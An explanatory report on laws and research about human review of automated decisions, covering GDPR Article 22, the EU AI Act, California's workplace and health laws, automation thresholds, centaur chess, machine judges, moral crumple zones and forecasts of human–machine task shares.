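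The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person affected ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A human may therefore be involved before the decision, in which case Article 22 does not apply, or afterwards, if the person affected asks.

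Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change the result reviews it meaningfully and, as Huq quotes the guidelines, "takes account of other factors". Routinely approving the machine's output does not count as review. But Huq notes that the regulation itself does not explain how to assess the quality of a review, and an outsider who sees only a signature cannot easily tell how long the officer spent on the file.

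The European Court of Justice considered a related question in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA would explain only its general method. It said that the weights were a trade secret and that the lenders who bought its scores made the actual decisions.

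The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's letter counted as the decision, there would be a gap in the law, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it, which partly addresses Huq's worry about relying on individuals.

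Under the ruling, a score that in effect settles a loan application therefore falls within Article 22 even if a loan officer signs every refusal. Similarly, if a private contractor scored rent claims and officers nearly always followed its scores, the contractor could legally count as the decision-maker. To avoid this, officers would have to give real weight to something other than the score, but the court did not say how much.

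Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that such a right can be made to work. He considers several purposes for it, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to stop focusing on the human in the loop and to support human agency by other means.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its duties on organisations. For "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to

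- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An untrained clerk who cannot overrule the system would not meet this requirement.

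The Act requires a capable overseer, but it does not generally require anyone to examine each decision. A trained supervisor who monitors a stream of benefit decisions and can stop it might comply without reading the rent claim. Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, is an exception. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislation can waive this in policing, border control and asylum.

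None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due from August 2026, but an amending law entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

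### California's doctors and managers

California has a narrower but more detailed law, which requires real review by specifying the reviewer's qualifications and what he or she must consider. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that determination after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

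In September 2026 California extended the idea to worker discipline and termination through Senate Bill 947. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, calling it overly broad. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. In a California State Senate press release, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the union federation that sponsored the new bill, defended it as a protection for "the dignity of work", an argument that does not depend on whether software or managers make more mistakes.

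From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists personnel files, work samples and witness interviews among the material to check. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the worker a notice stating that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result, and naming someone to contact. A violation can bring a $500 penalty, and the state can also order reinstatement.

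How demanding this is depends on what counts as corroboration. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a manager must have other evidence, such as performance reviews. But summaries by CDF Labor Law and the National Law Review say that the reviewer may use the data behind the output instead. Suppose a system recommends firing a saleswoman because its computer log shows her inactive for two days a week. A manager who checks only the log can confirm that the system added up the hours correctly, but won't discover that she spent those days visiting customers. An employer might also avoid the duties that come with primary reliance by claiming that the system was only one factor among several.

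On the same day, Newsom signed other laws that reserve work for professionals. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that another prevents lawyers from handing core tasks such as drafting briefs to AI. It describes the health care laws as ensuring that doctors can use their own judgement when a clinical tool is involved. That protects a doctor who disagrees with the software, which is different from requiring her to check it.

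### Looser rules in Britain and a proposal in Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Unless sensitive data such as health records are involved, an organisation may now make most significant decisions by machine alone. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

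The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision with only a token reviewer still counts as solely automated. That classification matters less than it did, because a British bank can now refuse a loan application without a loan officer or one of the old exceptions, as long as a person can reconsider the refusal if the applicant objects. An applicant who does not realise that the refusal was wrong, or who gives up, may never reach that person. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could make the test harder or easier to meet.

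In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when organisations may use them. The permitted grounds would remain contract, consent and specific legislation, but an organisation relying on a contract could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The proposal is in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act, so the law of July 2026 did not change Article 22. If the proposal passes in that form, a bank with plenty of loan officers could let software refuse applicants and involve an officer only for those who ask.

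## The view that hybrid systems are a stage on the way to full automation

Some writers would see Britain's looser rules as an early step towards removing people from most decisions. They think a person should be involved in a decision only as long as she improves it, and that people will eventually stop doing so because machines are getting better much faster. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) expects that translation software and self-driving cars will keep improving, but that the average human translator or driver probably won't, or at least not as fast.

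As a machine improves, a human reviewer whose skill stays the same can begin to add more mistakes than she removes. Suppose a machine proposes decisions on 1,000 rent claims and gets 100 of them wrong. The officer who reviews them catches 60% of the mistakes but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, so she removes 60 mistakes and adds 18. If the machine later gets only 20 wrong and she works exactly as before, she removes 12 mistakes and adds about 20.

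In this example, her review stops helping once the machine's error rate falls to about 3%. The department may want to stop paying for it sooner because, as in the claims office, her corrections have to be worth more than her wages. Her review also takes time. In a LessWrong discussion, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, one participant points out that some trading programs react in under 10 milliseconds, while a person needs about 250 just to agree with a program's decision. Another replies that speed matters little when a company hires someone or designs a product, because the company won't find out for a long time whether it chose well.

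The officer in the example never adapts as the machine improves. A more careful officer would notice how good it had become and overrule it only on strong evidence, so the case for removing the officer depends on how well people use a machine's advice.

### A model of when the machine should decide alone

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. "Bayesian" refers to the standard rule for changing a belief given new evidence, which gives more weight to more reliable evidence. In their model, a person estimates something uncertain, such as a self-employed claimant's monthly income. The person making the estimate has some evidence of her own and also sees the machine's estimate.

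If she combined her own judgment with the machine's perfectly, the department would never have a reason to remove her. She would know how reliable each was and how much they relied on the same evidence, and anything she knew that the machine did not would improve the result.

Experiments suggest that people often make a mistake called correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when both rest on the same information. An officer reads an invoice and puts the claimant's income at $1,500. The machine says $1,500 too, and she takes this as confirmation, although the machine read the same invoice. For a person who makes this mistake, the average squared error is

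error = 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

Here *a* is the precision of the machine's evidence (higher precision means smaller error). *T* is the total precision of the machine's evidence, the person's evidence and her prior knowledge. The overlap *λ* is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. The first term is the error she would make if the two sources were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. As the machine improves, the benefit of adding her evidence shrinks faster than the error added by the overlap. Beyond some level of machine skill, which Amin and colleagues call the automation threshold, the machine does better alone.

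An example shows why overlap lowers this threshold. Suppose each document about the claimant's income is typically wrong by $100, in either direction, and nobody knew anything about her income beforehand. The officer has four documents and the machine has eight. The officer's own estimate is typically off by $50 and the machine's by $35. If the officer combines the two and gives the machine's estimate twice the weight because it draws on twice as many documents, every shared document is counted twice.

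| Documents they share | Typical error if she counts each document once | Typical error if she counts shared documents twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $29 | $29 |
| 2 | $32 | $33 |
| 3 | $33 | $35 |
| 4 | $35 | $37 |

With two shared documents, the officer still improves on the machine's $35. With three she only matches it, and with four the department would do better to use the machine's figure unchanged. With each extra shared document, she adds less new information and double-counts more of the old, so a smaller lead over her is enough for the machine to do better alone.

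Amin and colleagues plot a case in which the person's prior knowledge is as informative as her new evidence. In this case, their formula puts the threshold at about 2.6 times the precision of her evidence when the overlap is 25%, and at 1.4 times when it is 50%. At 75%, the machine only has to match her. Above 75%, the pair never does better than the better of the two alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as machines improve, but this assumes that people never learn to use the advice better. Software that showed the officer which documents it had read would help her do so. The machine in the model is also limited to the evidence it has access to. If its records could make it at most twice as precise as the officer, it would never reach a threshold of 2.6. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research, so a benefits office or a hospital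 cannot yet use the model to determine how close it is to the threshold.

The same paper gives an example that favours keeping people even when they are no more accurate than machines. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83%, so adding the doctor can provide the confidence needed to treat.

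### Human-computer teams in chess

People on both sides of this argument cite chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. A year later he introduced a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. A team of a human and a computer became known as a "centaur", after the mythical creature, half human and half horse.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Kasparov wrote that teams of people and computers "dominated even the strongest computers" (quoted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010). By his account, the winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and finished ahead of grandmasters (quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*). He thought they won because they had a better process for working with their machines.

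*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, compares eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 with games that computers played alone in the same years. Regan judged the moves using Stockfish 4, a program from 2013. The freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The teams' advantage was therefore probably smaller than Kasparov's story suggests.

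By 2013 even the economist Tyler Cowen, an admirer of freestyle chess who had discussed it at length in his book *Average Is Over*, had doubts. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, lists what a person could contribute: choosing which lines the program should examine, managing its time, setting traps for the opponent's program, and noticing where two programs gave different answers so that both could search deeper. Most of these became harder as the programs improved.

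Human help stopped being useful earlier in short games than in long ones. According to the blog post, people had long been useless in games of a minute or less. In 90-minute games, the best teams were still ahead of computers around 2008, but perhaps not by 2013 or 2014. A program playing alone won a 2017 freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov still said that year that a team with a good operator could beat the top computers.

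People remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Almost all the games in the 32nd world championship, which began in 2020, were draws. The chess blog 200 Open Games (2023) counts only three wins in 119 games, after excluding the games of a player who withdrew and one odd resignation. Two of the three wins resulted from one-move blunders.

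In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), the new champion, admits that one of his wins came from a clerical error. He used to win by finding strong moves that the programs had missed, but he says this changed within about two years, when programs began using neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from examples. He thinks people may still have an edge in very long plans. In one game he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a single pawn, but it ended in a draw.

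With so many draws, it is hard to tell whether people still contribute anything. If neither side's program ever loses, a player who adds something useful gets the same result as one who adds nothing. In the LessWrong discussion, somebody suggested testing this by having 100 correspondence players each play against the top programs running alone, but nobody there cited a case where this had been tried.

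*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern, who said the centaur era in chess had lasted "barely a decade" and thought it irresponsible to have presented it as the future of work. A reader objected that a game with fixed rules and full information is a poor guide to other human activities. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while it favoured people. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said the centaur phase in software engineering may likewise be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. His company sells software that writes code, so he has an interest in people believing this.

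Gwern's reply is fair to Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection. A chess player and a program see the same board, so in Amin and colleagues' terms their information overlaps almost completely. The person should therefore become unnecessary early. An officer who has visited the claimant's flat knows things that aren't in any record, and could remain useful for much longer.

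### Volokh's case for machine judges

Unlike a chess game, a court case has no undisputed winner, so Volokh needs another way to tell when software is good enough to judge. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and perhaps ten average judges would write opinions on the same cases, and an expert panel would assess the opinions without knowing who wrote which.

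The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. It need not beat the best judge, just as the drill did not have to beat John Henry to be useful to the railway, which could not hire a whole team of men like him. The panel judges opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh argues that experts who are convinced by an opinion must believe its result is correct, so they can hardly say that its author is bad at judging.

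Volokh expects software to become a judge in stages. It would first interpret for witnesses, then write lawyers' briefs, and then draft opinions for a judge to approve. If judges almost never had to change the drafts and the program also passed the test, the court would promote it to judge. Law firms do something similar when they make an associate a partner and stop checking every brief. Volokh thinks the promotion would save money and also prevent human judges from bringing their own prejudices back into the program's work when they edit it. Businesses could try the idea first by agreeing to have a program arbitrate their disputes.

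Volokh values a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility only as means to fair, sound and efficient results. This is his main disagreement with those who want a person to answer for each serious decision. He is arguing about what people should accept if such software ever exists, not predicting that they will accept it. He thinks most American courts would need a constitutional amendment before using it.

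*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) treats the replacement of judges as certain and describes an imaginary country, founded in 2030, where "Judge.AI" applies the laws that human legislators write. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026) says that overburdened courts will probably find AI drafting irresistible, and that software can already draft a tentative ruling competently. If so, the technology is at Volokh's drafting stage. Chief Justice John Roberts, however, predicted in 2023 that "human judges will be around for a while" (quoted in Lat, *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*).

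### What a better average does not settle

Two equally accurate programs can treat people very differently. Suppose each gets 50 of 1,000 rent claims wrong, but one refuses 50 tenants who qualify and the other pays 50 people who do not. Choosing between them means deciding which mistake is worse, and people disagree about that for political and moral reasons. Volokh's panel would face the same disagreement, and he concedes that consumer groups and businesses might not agree on the right results for a program that arbitrates between them. He replies that the program only has to be as good as a human judge, but the two sides would need a shared standard to tell whether it is.

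An average can also hide rare failures. Volokh suggests a test of about ten tasks. If a program went badly wrong in one case in 100, ten randomly chosen cases would miss the problem 90% of the time. The test would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A larger test would catch problems that already exist, but not failures on a new kind of dispute that arises after the promotion. The consequences are also greater than with a bad human judge, because the same program might decide every case in the country. Volokh himself worries that litigants could discover a glitch and exploit it.

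His other evidence for promotion, that judges rarely change the drafts, is weak on its own. The referee in Nevada might also leave the software's drafts alone, because she has to do much more work if she disagrees with it. The blind contest is better evidence because the panel has no draft to approve.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to machine judges even if they predict perfectly what a good judge would decide, because the predictions would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. He considers that an undesirable basis for a ruling. Volokh would answer that only the opinion matters, however the program arrived at it. But an opinion that persuades a panel of experts may not persuade the person who lost, who did not choose the panel. An amendment with broad public support would go some way towards making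 the program's authority legitimate, but a department that simply stopped reviewing its software's decisions would have no such support.

### Loss of skill in supervisors

Bainbridge raised a more practical problem in *Ironies of Automation*. People keep a skill by using it, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may be out of practice when she has to take over. She will also be taking over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it themselves, but their successors won't have had that chance. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

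The same could happen in a welfare department. An officer who has decided thousands of rent claims knows what a suspicious tenancy agreement looks like, but someone hired to approve the software's decisions may never learn. If the department discovers a serious fault in the software ten years later, it may have nobody who can decide claims while engineers repair it.

A supporter of full automation could accept this argument against relying on an unpractised person as a safeguard, and remove the person. But lack of practice also makes comparisons between people and machines misleading. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a less skilled person lowers the automation threshold if the overlap stays the same. A department that automates most of its claims could therefore make its officers worse at judging them, then take their poor performance as proof that it doesn't need them.

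The department could prevent this by having officers decide some routine claims without seeing the machine's answer, which would also provide an independent check on the machine. But it would cost more than having the machine decide those claims.

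## The view that the human reviewer takes the blame without having control

Several critics think that people in hybrid systems are often held responsible for decisions they have too little knowledge, time or authority to change. For example, an officer who is too out of practice to judge a claim may still have to sign the department's letters. If the critics are right, keeping a person in the system may do little for accountability, and may even protect the people who designed, bought or managed the software.

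### Blame at Three Mile Island

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can, by accident or by design, absorb moral and legal blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but this arrangement protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

One of her main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted on 28 March 1979. At 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off some of the cooling water. The automatic system shut down the reactor and started the backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not replace it because someone had left another valve closed after a routine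 test two days earlier.

The operators in the control room saw and heard many alarms, but nothing there showed that the second valve was closed. The automatic system had a direct reading of the cooling water level, but the operators did not, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted, though no deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

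Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. The press relied on statements from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. A presidential commission later described systemic problems and recommended better control rooms, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

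He may be right about the cause, but that does not settle who was responsible. The operators did control the pumps, but they lacked knowledge, the other usual condition for moral responsibility. The designers of the control room could have given them that knowledge. The managers had more control and more knowledge than the operators. They had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

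### Air France 447 and the Therac-25

According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), the clearest example of a moral crumple zone is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them wrongly raised the nose, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), a summary by researchers who studied the crash, also attributes the disaster to interactions between the pilots and the aircraft.

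American news reports focused on the pilots, though the official investigation also cited the sensors, the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training. Elish thinks certification makes blaming the pilot more likely. Under the American standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together, so when a handover goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed. A benefits department would shift blame to its officers in the same way if it tested only its software's accuracy and treated every wrong refusal an officer approved as the officer's mistake.

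Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign of a malfunction except their patients' pain. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

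Elish credits automation with making flying much safer and does not oppose it. Her cases explain how blame can shift, but they are too few to show how often it does, and they concern public opinion more than court rulings. She expects self-driving cars to produce more cases, and suggests that the test driver of an Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 may be an example. A wrongly refused rent claim rarely makes the news, so the more common problem in a benefits office may be that nobody takes the blame.

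### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, considers routine decisions as well as accidents. He calls a system "quasi-automated" if it is automatic except that a person rubber-stamps the result.

One of Wagner's examples is the European practice of searching air passengers whom software has picked out from booking records and social media data. Formally, a border officer may ignore the software's suggestion. But officers have an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveller, according to the European Union's border agency. Police also use the searches to test the software, so an officer who skips some of them spoils the test. Wagner concludes that the software in effect decides whom to search. He says that if it is wrong, the officer is personally liable but the developers are not. He bases this claim about liability on conversations with people involved in the scheme,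 which are weaker evidence than a court ruling.

Self-driving cars that need a human backup are another example. Research that Wagner cites found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds. Wagner suggests that such a driver is there largely to reassure the public and to be liable for an accident.

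Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. A reviewer's role is more likely to be quasi-automated if she

- has little time for each decision;
- lacks the qualifications for the task;
- carries heavy liability if the system fails;
- gets little support, psychological or otherwise, with demanding or disturbing work;
- has to adapt to the system when it should have been designed to serve her;
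- cannot see all the relevant information;
- has no authority to change the decision, or almost never does so.

The officer with 200 rent claims to clear in a day fails at least the criterion of having enough time. But Wagner sets no thresholds, and two of the criteria need careful interpretation. A surgeon carries heavy liability and has real control, so liability is a warning sign only when it exceeds control. Frequent disagreement with the software can also be a bad sign. If the software gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, a perfect reviewer would overrule it 2% of the time. If her department expected her to disagree more often, she would have to overrule correct decisions.

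Wagner wants to extend the legal restrictions on fully automated decisions to quasi-automated ones. A company would then gain nothing from a token reviewer, and might give reviewers the time and training to do the job properly. Britain's 2025 Act already treats decisions with only token review as fully automated, though under looser restrictions.

He also criticises what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either the person or the machine must be at fault. European aviation rules offer an alternative called "just culture". Under it, front-line staff face punishment for gross negligence or deliberate violations, but not for actions that fit their training and experience. This lets investigators examine what was wrong with the system without first deciding whether the operator was at fault.

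### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Wagner's remedy works only if a reviewer with enough time, training and authority would catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts this. Of the 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise officials' discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

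He thinks none of these approaches offers reliable protection. Rules against solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial government systems, because a person already makes the final decision in them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and most of the research he reviews suggests they tend to follow bad advice and reject good advice. American judges, for example, have often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and this has increased the number of defendants in jail.

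Under the policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers should generally be able to overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh other information. Green replies that reviewers often overrule it wrongly, that explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. But he also cites one study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of a risk tool's errors.

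He thinks a mismatch underlies these findings. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot the software's bad predictions. His argument is most convincing when the staff and the software have the same evidence, as a player and a program do in chess.

Green's other objection is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. When the public raised concerns, the service called the algorithm only a "second opinion". An agency can so take credit when the software works and blame the staff when it doesn't. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators.

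*State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on risk scores, is another of Green's examples. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was accurate enough and whether software should influence a sentence at all.

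### Green's alternative

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, starting with a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, because better accuracy or supervision would not make them just. For other uses, an algorithm's suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

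| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

A well-tested program could check whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit, because that takes little discretion. Deciding whether an unusual tenancy is genuine takes more discretion, so the department would have to show that the program helps its officers.

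An agency that plans for people and software to work together would have to test them together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring once it is in use. He would presume that human oversight does not work until the agency produces evidence that it does.

The agency would then publish its report and would need approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt the procedure they use to publish draft regulations and respond to public comments.

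In Bovens's terms, Green's plan makes agency leaders answer to a forum that can question them and refuse permission, instead of leaving the officer to answer for a system she did not choose. Officers could still be blamed, but only for failing to do what anyone could reasonably expect of them. The plan has drawbacks. Staff keep making mistakes while the agency tests better software, and the public can reject a good system, as happened with Flint's pipe-finding software.

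### Nine jobs for the human in the loop

A test of human oversight needs a definition of success. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that legislators often add a person without deciding on that person's purpose. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after 1950s lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators add a human to make up for the machine's weaknesses and assume that the result will combine the strengths of both, but it may instead combine human slowness and bias with the machine's rigidity.

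The three disagree about how well people and algorithms make decisions, but they agree that the law should be clear about the human's role. They distinguish nine roles, shown here with a benefits officer as the human.

| Role | What the officer is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
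| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Make sure the claimant is treated with respect |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision and face any penalty |
| Stand-in | Represent human judgement, or show that a human was involved |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might replace |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

One officer could fill several of these roles but is unlikely to fill all of them, because they need different skills, time and powers. She can correct mistakes only if she reads individual files closely and is ready to disagree with the software. She can provide resilience only if she watches the whole stream of claims and stays in practice at deciding them without the software. Explaining a refusal to the claimant takes time that she could spend on the next file, and slowing the process down conflicts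 with any target for the number of files she clears. She could fairly be held accountable for a faulty matching rule only if she had the power to change it, but her manager has that power.

Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the whole system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them. They cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successful examples.

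### Designing a better role

Defenders of hybrid systems can accept much of this criticism and still want to keep the reviewer, since a badly designed job can be redesigned. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment discusses the work of the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who suggests that a hybrid may be preferable to either people or algorithms alone, and that the aim should be progress rather than perfection. The post replies that the best of both worlds is "often illusory", but treats the difficulties as problems to work on step by step. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, also warns that judges may trust software too much or too little, but thinks there is still time to design such systems well because their structure has not yet settled.

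Some philosophers and lawyers call the goal "meaningful human control". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains that the idea is meant to close responsibility gaps by working out how much influence and awareness a person needs. Green notes that there is no agreement on what it requires in practice.

Wagner accepts the defenders' reply most fully, since he wants reviewers to have more time, training and authority, and to take on more liability in return. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person should be involved, but their proposals would improve the role wherever the law creates it. Green accepts that better design could help, for example by having officials make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. But he wants proof of this in advance, and he argues that even perfect reviewers could not make an unjust system just and might make it harder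 to oppose.

Elish's cases suggest that some roles may be impossible to fix. She reports that Google changed the focus of its self-driving car programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in an emergency.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, is the least willing to accept a better role for the reviewer as the answer. He would keep automated decisions out of high-risk settings until machines can deliberate with people. Like Matthias, he argues that an organisation with enough people to review every decision properly would not need the automation.

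The staffing cost is a serious problem. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, an officer can do 32 in an eight-hour day, so 200 claims would need more than six officers instead of one. But Clyde goes too far, because checking a prepared file can be quicker than deciding a claim from scratch, and not every claim needs a review. The department could have officers properly review the riskiest claims and openly treat the rest as automated. Letters for the automated claims would name the manager responsible for the system instead of an officer who had never read the file.

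## Are shared decisions becoming more common? Forecasts and usage data

Improving the human reviewer's role will matter little if organisations soon stop using reviewers. Wu expects hybrid systems to spread, while Amin and colleagues expect machines eventually to decide alone. Employers and consultants have published relevant forecasts, and some data now exist on how people use AI at work, but few of the figures are counts of decisions.

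### What employers expect by 2030

In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, employers estimated that people did 47% of their organisations' tasks mainly on their own, technology did 22%, and the two did 30% together. They expected the three shares to be almost equal by 2030.

An even split sounds like a large increase in shared work, but shared work starts at 30% and needs to grow very little to reach a third. The Forum puts the fall in the human share at nearly 15 percentage points. It attributes about 82% of the fall to automation and 19% to collaboration (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding):

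0.82 × 15 ≈ 12 points to technology

0.19 × 15 ≈ 3 points to people and technology together

| Who does the task | 2025 | Change | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people | 47% | −15 | about 32% |
| Mainly technology | 22% | +12 | about 34% |
| Both | 30% | +3 | about 33% |

Employers therefore expect about four times as much work to move to technology as into collaboration. This fits the view that hybrids are a stage on the way to full automation. It is also consistent with Wu's plan to have software settle routine cases alone, since a benefits office that followed it would report most of its claims as work done by technology.

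Employers' expectations differ widely between sectors. In health care and government, employers expect collaboration to account for nearly half of the fall in the human share. In insurance and pensions, and in telecommunications, they expect automation to account for more than 95% of it. Laws that keep people involved and differences in liability may explain part of this variation, but the survey did not test either explanation.

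Employers in four sectors (oil and gas, chemicals and advanced materials, electronics, and financial services) expect shared work to shrink. The Forum reports this as an "automation share" of more than 100%. For example, if people's own share of the work fell by 10 percentage points and technology's share rose by 12, the automation share would be 120%, and shared work would shrink by two points.

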